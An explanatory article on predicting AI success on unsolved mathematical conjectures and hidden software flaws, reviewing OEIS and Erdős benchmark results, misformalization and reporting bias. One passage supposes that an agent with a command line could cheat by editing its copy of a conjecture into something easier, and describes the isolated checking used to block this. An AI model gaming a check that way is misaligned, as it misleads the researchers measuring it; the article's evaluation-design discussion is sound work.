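# Predicting how hard a task will be for AI before anyone knows the solution

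## What it means to predict difficulty before an answer is known

Predicting the difficulty of a task means estimating, from facts about the task, how likely a person or a machine is to succeed. Examiners routinely do this for questions they know the answers to. But since about 2025, people have also given AI systems tasks whose answers nobody knows, such as settling open mathematical conjectures or finding unnoticed flaws in software. People would like to know the odds of success beforehand so they can decide which of these tasks to give an AI system, how much to spend on each, or how much to worry about a piece of old code.

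The Erdős–Straus conjecture is a mathematical example of the problem. The conjecture is that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for three different whole numbers x, y and z. For n = 5, one such sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Anyone can try small values of n by hand, but a proof has to cover every n. The conjecture was still open in August 2026, when *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) included it in a list of 68 unsolved conjectures for testing AI systems. Its status may have changed since then, because De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to longstanding open questions in October.

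A program that opens image files might contain a line that copies as many bytes as the file's header specifies, without checking that they fit in the memory set aside for them. An attacker who noticed this could write an image file that takes over the computer, but the line looks much like the lines around it, and nobody has noticed. Unlike with the conjecture, nobody knows that there is a problem, so a forecast has to cover both whether a flaw exists and whether a searcher would find it.

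### Why the usual measures fail

Test designers commonly measure a question's difficulty by the share of test-takers who get it right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) applies a similar measure to language models, using the fraction of a group of models that answer a question incorrectly. This fraction depends on which models are in the group, and calculating it requires a known correct answer. Even in principle, it is not much use for unsolved problems, because everyone so far has failed to solve them. It would be 100% for both the well-known Erdős–Straus conjecture and a question that someone wrote down in 1950 and forgot.

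Solving time also can't be measured until someone has solved the task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) studies a website of mathematical programming puzzles and measures how hard each puzzle is for people by averaging the five fastest recorded solving times. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from models' success rates and converts it into human working time, using tasks that people have already completed and timed. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is still unsolved, so there is only a lower bound on its solving time.

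A third measure is the length or complexity of the solution, which can be assessed only once there is a solution to examine. In May 2026 an AI system disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about distances between points in the plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), W. T. Gowers asked how complex the new solution was, and whether people can still find proofs more complex than any that AI can find.

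### Facts from before and after the solution

A forecast of a task's difficulty can use only *ex-ante* features, which are facts someone can record before anyone has solved the task, such as its age or the number of past attempts. *Ex-post* features, such as the length of the proof, the hours it took, and the techniques it used, exist only once there is a solution.

In practice, it is easy to confuse what was known before a problem was solved with what the solution revealed. Once a proof appears, people describe the problem by its proof. They say it "only needed standard methods", and this comes to be treated as the reason AI could solve it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that nobody can know in advance which problems, if any, in its benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, require new theory. Only analysis of the solutions will show that. The fact that a problem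 needed no new theory may therefore explain very well why AI solved it, but nobody could have used that fact to predict the success.

An expert's guess estimates an ex-post quantity, but the guess is ex-ante if the expert writes it down before the answer is known. For the same benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement describes asking mathematicians how long the person best able to solve each problem would need for a 50% chance of success. The mathematicians warned that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". They also rated *notability*, meaning how much mathematicians would care about a solution. That rating is also ex-ante, but a problem can score high on notability and low on difficulty, or the reverse.

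### Four candidate predictors

Most of the published evidence concerns four ex-ante features: prior human scrutiny, age, defect history and complexity. Each of them supports two opposite expectations.

**Prior human scrutiny** is the serious effort that people have already spent on a task. If fifty capable mathematicians have tried a problem and failed, it is presumably hard, so AI success should fall as scrutiny rises. This measure is unreliable for little-studied problems, which may be unsolved only because few people tried them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, forgotten, and solvable by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The measure may also overstate the difficulty of much-studied problems, because a model can build on the partial results already published, and the people who studied the problem may all have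 tried similar approaches. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Scrutiny is also hard to measure, since people seldom publish failed attempts. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) studied conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences, and counted citations of each sequence to estimate scrutiny. He notes that a paper can cite a sequence without addressing the conjecture about it.

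**Age** is easier to record. If a problem has stayed open for eighty years, through several generations of mathematicians, that suggests it is hard. But age doesn't measure how many people have tried to solve it. An old question that very few people have read has been tested less than a recent one in a busy field, and it may also predate methods that would now solve it. Age is also ambiguous for software. People have had longer to find and repair flaws in old code, but it may have been written when programmers took fewer precautions, and perhaps nobody has read it since.

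**Defect history** is the record of where people have found flaws before. Past flaws could predict more flaws nearby, because whatever caused them (a rushed design, an awkward file format) probably caused others. They could also predict fewer, because each discovery brings in reviewers who repair the surrounding code too, so a file with ten past flaws could now be the cleanest in the program. The record is also incomplete. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a thesis on secure software engineering, studies dormant defects, which go unnoticed for a long time after programmers introduce them. It concludes that data on releases less than a year old will miss most of their defects. A file with no recorded flaws may therefore be sound, or it may be one that nobody has examined.

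**Complexity** in software usually means how large or tangled the code is. *Defect Prediction with Content-based Features* (2024) describes the standard measures, which include the number of lines and *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths that execution can take through the code. Researchers often combine these with *code churn*, which is how much the code changed over a period. *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (2019) explains that designers of models for predicting *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit, adopted the same measures because they regarded vulnerabilities as a special kind of defect.

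Complicated code is usually expected to contain more mistakes, which would give a searcher more to find, but it is also harder to understand, which should make each mistake harder to find. If a file contains k mistakes and a searcher finds each one with probability q, the expected number of finds is k × q. Complexity may well raise k while lowering q, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. In mathematics, the only complexity visible beforehand is that of the statement, which is a poor guide to difficulty. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, can be stated in one line but remains unsolved.

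### Difficult for which model, at what price?

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) calls difficulty "subjective" because it depends on who faces the task and what counts as success. The same tasks tend to be hard for people and AI systems, but only up to a point. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on items that more of the human judges had answered correctly. Yet the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed, and the study found no single reason why. The mismatch remains when models are asked to estimate how hard questions are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared such estimates with the actual difficulty of exam questions for students, and found that the models agreed with one another more than with the students' results. This matters for all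 four predictors because a history of human failure on a task is mainly evidence of how hard the task is for people.

A task's difficulty also depends on which AI model attempts it and how much is spent. On the same 100 OEIS conjectures, with a limit of $200 per conjecture, Adamczewski found that Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved (proved or disproved) 29, while Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. The success rate also rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

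Whether a model solves a problem also depends partly on luck. Adamczewski and Bloom had one model, GPT-6 Astra, try some of their problems repeatedly. It resolved one of them in six out of six attempts and another in one out of three. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Three attempts are far too few to estimate p reliably, but if p were one third, the chance of success would be 33% with one attempt and 70% with three. A forecast that a problem is "hard for AI" therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the budget and the number of attempts.

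### Checking an answer that nobody had

Without an answer key, attempts have to be checked another way. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both a conjecture and its proof. Lean converts the proof into a complete chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. Mathematicians who trust the kernel can therefore accept the result without having to trust whoever wrote the proof.

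The kernel does not check whether a theorem's statement means what was intended or whether the theorem is worth proving. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. If the Lean statement differs from the intended conjecture, an error known as *misformalization*, a valid proof can settle the wrong question. Adamczewski expects such faulty statements to be easier to resolve than correct ones, so they would tend to inflate a success rate. Lean will also certify trivial theorems, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

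A task may also be impossible as stated. Some conjectures could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof exists. Other tasks ask for a particular object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that may not exist or may be too large for a computer to check. Adamczewski reports that Epoch AI estimates between 10% and 40% of its Open Problems are unsolvable for reasons like these. Similarly, a software task may ask for vulnerabilities in a file that has none. Failure on an impossible task looks the same as failure on a hard one, so a prediction of success can be wrong even if the difficulty estimate was right.

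### How to score a forecast

An example with invented numbers illustrates the standard measures. A program has 1,000 files, of which 20 are vulnerable. A predictor flags 250 files for inspection, including 16 of the vulnerable ones.

| Measure | What it means | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all files that are vulnerable | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Recall | Share of vulnerable files that the predictor flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
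| Precision | Share of flagged files that are vulnerable | 16 of 250, or 6.4% |

This predictor flags 80% of the vulnerable files, but only 6.4% of the files it flags are vulnerable, since 234 of the 250 are clean. It is still worth having, because a reviewer who follows it reads about 16 files for each vulnerable one, compared with 50 when choosing at random. Plain accuracy would be a bad way to judge it, because the predictor classifies 76% of the files correctly, while a useless one that never flags anything scores 98%.

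Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 files were vulnerable, and the predictor caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of clean files, its precision would be about 46%. Precision measured on files where flaws are common therefore does not carry over to files where flaws are rare.

Many predictors give each item a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these with the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. With ties counted as half, the invented predictor reaches 0.78, well above guessing, even though it is wrong about fifteen of every sixteen files it flags.

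*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 conjectures a 10% chance of being solved, about ten should be solved. Good calibration does not imply a useful ranking. Someone who gave each of the 1,000 files a 2% chance of being vulnerable would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer couldn't use those forecasts to decide which files to check first.

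None of these measures can correct for a biased sample. *Selection bias* arises when the tasks that people attempt, or the results that they report, are not typical of the whole set. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI successes in mathematics get announced and failures do not, so the success rate is unknown. This can make an ex-ante feature look predictive when it is worthless. Suppose people try an AI system on 90 obscure problems and 10 famous ones, and it solves a tenth of each. The published list will show nine obscure problems and one famous one, and readers may wrongly conclude that obscure problems are easier. To rule that out, researchers have to choose the set of problems in advance and report the result for every one.

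## The OEIS conjectures: attention, proposer and age against AI success

For his OEIS Open benchmark, Adamczewski ran AI models on a fixed list of 492 open conjectures and counted both failures and successes. He also recorded features of each conjecture that could be known beforehand: how much people have cited the sequence it concerns, who proposed the conjecture, and when. The study therefore compares these features with the models' results.

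### An encyclopedia of sequences

Each sequence in the OEIS has an entry with an A-number, a definition, the first terms, and often comments, formulas and references. Entry A051293, for example, counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Contributors who notice a pattern can add it to the entry as a conjecture. In 2003, Benoit Cloitre added a conjectured formula for how fast the count in A051293 grows, and an AI model proved it in 2026 for $33.

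Volunteer editors reject sequences that are ill-defined, contrived or uninteresting, but a conjecture can remain in an entry for years without anyone trying to prove it. Some of these conjectures can be proved with ordinary methods once a mathematician looks at them. *Proofs of Several Conjectures From the OEIS* (Fried, 2025) proved several with "mostly elementary" methods.

Others are false, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove them. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the sum of 1/(d + k) over all divisors d of a number n, where k is a fixed positive integer. Part of it was that two different values of n never give sums with the same fractional part. An AI model disproved this for $25 with a counterexample for k = 31 that anyone can check by hand. For n = 5 the sum is 1/32 + 1/36, which is 17/288. For n = 1829, whose divisors are 1, 31, 59 and 1829, the sum is 1/32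 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860, which is also 17/288.

The 492 conjectures come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS and asked Gemini, Google's language model, to pick 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". A Gemini-based agent then translated the 500 into Lean. The team dropped eight because of problems with a Lean upgrade.

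The last of Gemini's criteria is a forecast of AI success. The team reported no attempts on the 2,149 conjectures that Gemini didn't select, so we can't tell how accurate that forecast was. The success rates below therefore apply to conjectures that a model had already selected as promising, and AI might succeed less often on conjectures drawn at random from the OEIS.

### What the models resolved, and at what price

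Tsoukalas and colleagues at DeepMind report that their system, AlphaProof Nexus, proved 44 of the 492 conjectures. It also solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. In this system, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a shared pool of unfinished proofs, a cheaper model ranks the drafts, and a specialized prover called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps.

Adamczewski used the same Lean statements with a much simpler agent, a language model that repeatedly reasons, runs a command and reads the result. It had a command line, a text editor, and a tool that reported how much time and money remained. It also had Lean and standard mathematical software, but no internet access. The agent could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and it stopped when it succeeded, had spent $50, or had worked for 72 hours. The spending limit was $200 on OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures.

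A model with a command line could try to cheat, for instance by editing its copy of the conjecture into something easier. To prevent this, only the text of the finished proof leaves the model's environment. A separate environment compiles it, and a third checks that it proves the original statement without extra assumptions.

| System | Conjectures | Spending limit for each | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
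| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 (Lite) | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 (Lite) | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 (Lite) | $200 | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), more than three times the AlphaProof Nexus total. The average cost per resolved conjecture was similar, at $6 to $10 depending on the model, compared with roughly $10 for AlphaProof Nexus. The simple agent had the advantage of using models released two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

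The two totals may also count different things. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe their 44 as proofs that passed a manual review, which checked that the conjectures were correctly formalized and previously unproven, so the reviewers may have rejected others. Adamczewski understands them to have reviewed 44 and found no errors, and nobody reviewed his 147 in the same way.

Spending more helped, and at a fairly steady rate. For each run, Adamczewski plotted the share of conjectures resolved by the time the model had spent a given amount on each. The curves rise by the ten points per tenfold increase already mentioned, with no clear plateau at $200. If s is the success rate in percentage points at a spending limit of x dollars, then

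s(x) ≈ s(50) + 10 × log₁₀(x/50).

Raising the limit from $50 to $200 would therefore add about six points for the same model. The estimate is imperfect because the agents are told their budgets and may behave differently with a larger one. A feature that separates successes from failures at $50 also might not separate them at $5,000.

Published partial results might make a much-studied problem easier for a model. In one side experiment, giving agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not raise the success rate on Lite. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the models had presumably read much of the literature in training, and if most of the conjectures have received little attention, there may have been few partial results to find.

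### A proof for $130 and a proof for $3

The most expensive resolution that Adamczewski lists concerns sequence A364173, whose terms are

a(n) = (9n)! (2n)! (3n/2)! / ((9n/2)! (4n)! (3n)! n!).

When n is odd, 3n/2 is not a whole number, so its factorial is defined by the gamma function. In 2023 Peter Bala conjectured that p³ʳ divides a(npʳ) − a(npʳ⁻¹) for every prime p ≥ 5 and all positive whole numbers n and r. In the smallest case, p = 5 and n = r = 1, this means that 125 divides a(5) − a(1). Since a(5) = 2,976,412,336,128 and a(1) = 128, the difference ends in three zeros and is therefore divisible by 125.

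Checking cases like this is easy, but the proof has to cover infinitely many primes. It first rewrites the half-integer factorials in terms of ordinary factorials and products of odd numbers. It then factors out all the powers of p, leaving products of numbers not divisible by p. The conjecture follows if certain ratios of these products differ from 1 by a multiple of p³ʳ.

To show that, the proof expands the products and uses cancellations between reciprocals. A standard one pairs k with pʳ − k, because

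1/k + 1/(pʳ − k) = pʳ / (k(pʳ − k)),

and the sum of each pair has gained a factor of pʳ. Getting all the way to p³ʳ takes further identities of this kind. The terms of the sequence are only conjectured to be whole numbers, and the proof assumes that they are. At $130, this conjecture was out of reach under the $50 limit.

The cheap example is A103311, a sequence made by transforming the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). In 2005 Paul Barry conjectured that every term is a Fibonacci number, ignoring minus signs. A model proved this for $3. It guessed ten formulas, one for each possible last digit of the index n, each built from neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. It then checked that the guessed sequence starts with the same values as the real one and follows the same rule for computing each term from the previous four, so the two sequences are identical. Each of the ten formulas simplifies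 to a single Fibonacci number, possibly with a minus sign.

Barry's conjecture had been open for about two decades and Bala's for about three years, so a forecaster who relied on age would have ranked them in the wrong order. One pair can't establish a general pattern, which is why the breakdowns across all 492 conjectures are useful.

### Citations, proposers and dates

The 492 conjectures concern 444 different sequences. For each sequence, Adamczewski downloaded the OEIS entry and its full revision history. He then had GPT-5.5 match every Lean statement to the sentence it came from and identify who proposed the conjecture and when. The model had to distinguish proposers from people who had only edited or verified an entry. It named a proposer for 488 conjectures and a date for 489, and it rated 443 of its answers as high-confidence.

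He measured attention in two ways. The first is the number of links and references on the sequence's OEIS page, excluding internal files. The second is the number of works in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, whose full text mentions the sequence. Other disciplines use codes similar to A-numbers, so to avoid false matches he searched for the A-number alone only in four areas of mathematics and related computing. In other fields, he required the sequence's OEIS web address, or the A-number together with the word "OEIS".

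Both counts leave out references to the DeepMind team's own results, which had already begun to appear on OEIS pages. An AI proof can itself attract a citation, so counting these references would have made solved conjectures look more studied than they were before the attempt, and the feature would no longer have been ex-ante.

An appendix to the paper charts the results against these features, for the full set and for Lite:

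- the success rate by number of citations on the OEIS page, and by number of OpenAlex works;
- the number of conjectures from each proposer, and how many of them the models solved;
- the success rate by the year of the proposal.

Adamczewski introduces the charts in one sentence and draws no conclusion from them in the text. He doesn't say whether cited or old conjectures are harder or easier. Elsewhere he writes that current data cannot reliably show how much mathematical interest these conjectures have received.

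This restraint is sensible, partly because dividing a few hundred conjectures into groups leaves some groups small. Suppose a group contains 20 conjectures and a model resolves 30% of them. The standard error of that rate is about 10 percentage points, as much as a tenfold increase in spending would add to the rate. Two such groups would have to differ by nearly 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

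The charts for Lite combine several runs on the same 100 conjectures, but the repeated runs add less evidence than their number suggests, because a conjecture that one model finds easy will often be easy for the next. Ten attempts on one conjecture give much less evidence about whether a feature predicts success than one attempt on each of ten conjectures.

In the proposer charts, a conjecture counts as solved if any run resolved it. The full set had three runs and Lite had ten, with four times the money. A proposer's conjectures will therefore tend to look more solvable on the Lite chart, regardless of how hard they are.

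### What the features leave out

Attention to sequence A001359 is a poor guide to attention to the benchmark's conjecture about it. The sequence lists the smaller member of each pair of twin primes, such as 3 and 5 or 11 and 13, and twin primes are among the most studied objects in number theory. But the conjecture is a side remark about the remainder from dividing the factorial of a prime by the next prime. Thomas Ordowski and Robert Israel proposed it in 2016, and a model proved it for $5.

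The OpenAlex count may also miss real attention, because a paper about twin primes need not mention A001359. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS page lists no links or references, which could mean either that people tried the conjecture and didn't publish their failures or that it was neglected.

Even a perfect record of attention, proposer and date for each sequence would omit what the conjecture claims, which affects how hard it is to prove. In 2019 Ordowski conjectured that a statement about sequence A309132 is equivalent to the Agoh–Giuga conjecture, a long-standing question about prime numbers. A model proved the equivalence for $23. If Ordowski had conjectured the statement itself, the sequence, proposer and year would have been the same, but the task would have been as hard as proving Agoh–Giuga. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous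 unsolved one, although mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

The proposer is also an ambiguous feature. The conjectures come from 127 people, but Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the full set and 36% of Lite, so any pattern across the whole set may be largely a pattern in his work. People also tend to return to the same kinds of question. The four conjectures that were most expensive to resolve were all proposed by Peter Bala, and all concern the remainders left when terms are divided by powers of a prime. If his conjectures turned out to be unusually expensive, the subject could be the reason, and a forecaster would do better to look at the subject directly.

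Dates have a similar problem. Conjectures from a year when one prolific contributor was active may look hard or easy because of that person's favourite topics. The recorded date almost always marks when the conjecture first appeared in the OEIS, so a question posed earlier elsewhere would look newer than it is.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

All of these comparisons also assume that conjectures counted as resolved really are resolved, which is not always true. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, told SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences, that models had settled 160 of the 492 conjectures across all his experiments, and asked readers to check the Lean statements first. Within hours, Antti Karttunen replied that the supposed disproof of his own conjecture about A379240 was "certainly false". A376418 had been confused with A129251 somewhere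 in the process.

In another case, which D. S. McNeil found, the original conjecture said that a certain sequence has a value for every positive whole number n. The Lean version covered every natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and the model disproved it with n = 0. When another AI system wrote up the proof in English, it included a note that this did not refute the original conjecture.

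In both cases the proof is valid but the statement is wrong. As a precaution, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove that each Lean definition produces the first few terms of its sequence. But this test checks only the definition, so it cannot catch a mistake in the claim about the sequence, such as including zero.

Mistakes of this kind are common even when people review the statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of problems in Lean whose maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts them into three levels: errors in translating a clear statement, statements that left something implicit, and sources that did not match what their author meant. The SeqFan examples look like plain translation errors. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the library. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find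 misformalizations.

OEIS Open faces the same danger. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a different proof checker, which rejected proofs of five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to verify, so the total fell only from 147 to 144. The recheck could not detect well-formed statements that mean the wrong thing.

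Price offers a rough warning sign. Adamczewski told the list to treat any conjecture settled for less than $5 with scepticism, and said his vague impression was that most of those above a few dollars were probably fine. It is a reasonable rule for deciding what to check first, but it makes mistakes in both directions:

| Sequence | Listed cost | What the accepted proof does |
|---|---|---|
| A103311 | $3 | Proves the Fibonacci conjecture described above |
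| A145062 | $3 | Shows that a sequence matches another one, which the Lean version had defined as a copy of it |
| A379240 | $6 | Disproves a statement about the wrong sequence |
| A383466 | $10 | Proves a claim about overlapping five-pointed stars from which the Lean version had removed the geometry |

In the mailing-list thread, Adamczewski said the A379240 disproof cost less than $1. The $6 in the table is from the paper, which lists costs for only two of the models. Disproving the same faulty statement can evidently cost less than $5 in one run and more in another.

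Translation errors would distort the breakdowns most if they were more common in some groups than in others. Suppose two groups of 100 conjectures are equally hard, and a model resolves a quarter of the correctly translated statements and all of the faulty ones. If the first group contains 4 faulty statements and the second contains 16, the measured success rates are 28% and 37%. If the second group were the rarely cited sequences, neglected conjectures would appear easier, even though translation errors caused the whole difference. Nobody has checked all 492 statements, so we can't correct for this yet.

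### The missing famous problems

Even a cleaner list of statements would be a poor test of whether prior human scrutiny predicts AI success, because Gemini had instructions to leave out the famous problems. Nearly all the remaining conjectures have probably had little attention, so the charts can at most compare neglected conjectures with slightly less neglected ones. If scrutiny has a large effect only when it is heavy, and almost none when it is light, the charts would look flat and scrutiny would wrongly seem useless as a predictor.

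Results on harder problems suggest that AI success rates do change outside this narrow range. On the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom used, most of which have received a lot of attention, the best model resolved 3% with $300 per problem, compared with 44% on Lite with $200. But Bloom chose those problems because they looked difficult and interesting, so the gap cannot be attributed to attention alone.

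## The Erdős problems: obscure problems and an expert's advance selection

The Erdős problems vary more than the OEIS conjectures in how much attention they have received. Some have occupied specialists for decades, while others appeared once in a paper and almost nobody has worked on them. AI systems have attempted hundreds of them at a time, and the researchers have reported how many they tried. In August 2026, Bloom listed the unsolved problems he considered most difficult and interesting, and five models then attempted all of them, so his list is an expert forecast that can be checked against the results.

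The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed problems in over 1,000 papers and in letters to colleagues. The problems range from minor curiosities to central open questions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in 2023 he began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 his catalogue held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

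### What "open" means in the catalogue

In practice, an Erdős problem is labelled "open" when at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one, according to a description that *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes from an earlier paper. A problem Erdős posed fifty years ago may still be listed as open because people tried it and failed, because nobody tried, or because somebody solved it and nobody noticed. Only the failed attempts would be evidence that the problem is hard.

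Unnoticed solutions turned out to be common. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted an AI proof for problem 333, believing this was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The answer to problem 1089 appears in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realized that they were answering Erdős. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

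OpenAI had the same difficulty in October 2025, when it announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. All ten solutions were already in the literature. The company faced a backlash because some of its researchers had presented the solutions as breakthroughs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Bloom had expected many of the problems to be easier than their age suggested. He hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", and some of the proofs were already years old. So a problem's recorded age can include decades after its solution was published.

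### Three sweeps and what they counted

Google DeepMind built an agent called Aletheia on its Gemini Deep Think model. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the agent attempted all 700 problems that the catalogue then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its verifier, also a language model, checks them for mistakes. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed this check.

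| Stage of the Aletheia sweep | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solutions, two of them to only part of a problem | 4 | 0.6% |

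Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were valid mathematics but relied on a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Bloom's site defines its terms, but Aletheia wasn't given these definitions, so it often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the written problem was wrong. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, but outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the problem in a 1995 paper.

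Of the 13 that remained, nine were not new. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature and had arrived at the other four independently. The team at one point believed it had nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as the team searched further and consulted more experts. Every reduction came from sorting out the earlier literature rather than from an error in the mathematics. Finding out whether an answer was new took longer than checking whether it was correct.

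Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to problem 1051 was the most substantial, but only four of the five mathematicians who graded the original proof accepted it as complete. The fifth thought it skipped an important step.

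They conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved were open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". This is a reasonable interpretation, but they made it after seeing the solutions. The team did not rate all 700 problems for obscurity beforehand, so we don't know how often Aletheia succeeded on obscure problems compared with well-known ones. The mathematicians also did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier had rejected, some of which may have been correct.

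Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, is a public log of attempts on open problems, mostly by GPT-5.2 Pro, and it includes the failures. Volunteers label each attempt, distinguishing mistakes from answers that only satisfy the wording ("technicality"), answers that follow immediately from standard results ("trivial"), and answers that reproduce earlier work ("known"). The site's "solved" status means only that the model claimed a solution, so a success rate calculated from it will be much higher than one calculated from the "accepted" label.

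AlphaProof Nexus, which also attempted the OEIS conjectures, removed one source of error by writing its proofs in Lean. It succeeded on 9 of 353 Lean statements, or 2.5%. One Erdős problem can have several such statements, covering separate parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom recounted the nine and found that they belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Lean did not prevent misreadings. For two of the statements, the agent first found proofs that used the wrong notion of density, a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set takes up. The team corrected the statements, and the agent solved them again.

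Two statements listed under the same problem number can differ greatly in difficulty, as Problem 138 shows. It concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that, however you colour the numbers from 1 to N in two colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit, a variant Erdős posed in 1981. The main question is whether W(k) eventually outgrows every exponential function, such as 2ᵏ or 100ᵏ. That was still open in August 2026, and Bloom put it on his list of the hardest problems. A forecaster who recorded only the problem number and the proposer would have given both statements the same odds.

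Not all of the solved problems were obscure. Erdős and Sárközy posed problem 12 in 1970, and several papers had addressed it before AlphaProof Nexus resolved two of its three parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that their successes, on the Erdős problems and in other research, lie mainly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization. Lean's mathematical library is well developed in these fields, and their problems often break up into manageable steps. Anyone can record library coverage in advance, but it partly predicts how easily a model can write down a proof, as opposed to finding one.

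### The failures that go unreported

The sweeps are unusual in reporting how many problems were tried. In a January post, Tao (2026) called the failure to report negative results one of the biggest statistical biases in judging AI's success rate. People and companies have little reason to report that their model made no progress on a problem, and when they do, fewer people share the news. Tao praised the log by Ivanisvili and Seven as a remedy, and estimated from it that the true success rate on the Erdős problems was only one or two percent.

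With about 600 open problems, a success rate of one or two percent still yields 6 to 12 solutions, and someone who hears only about those could easily conclude that AI was steadily solving the whole catalogue. Tao thought that the successes were overwhelmingly near the easy end, and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

Reporting bias alone probably doesn't explain why the early successes were easy problems. People have more reason to announce a solution to a famous problem than to an obscure one, so the bias should make famous problems overrepresented among the known successes, yet most of those successes were minor. A better alternative explanation is that most problems in the catalogue are minor, so most of the solved ones would be too, even if difficulty made no difference. Ruling that out would require classifying the whole catalogue by difficulty before the attempts.

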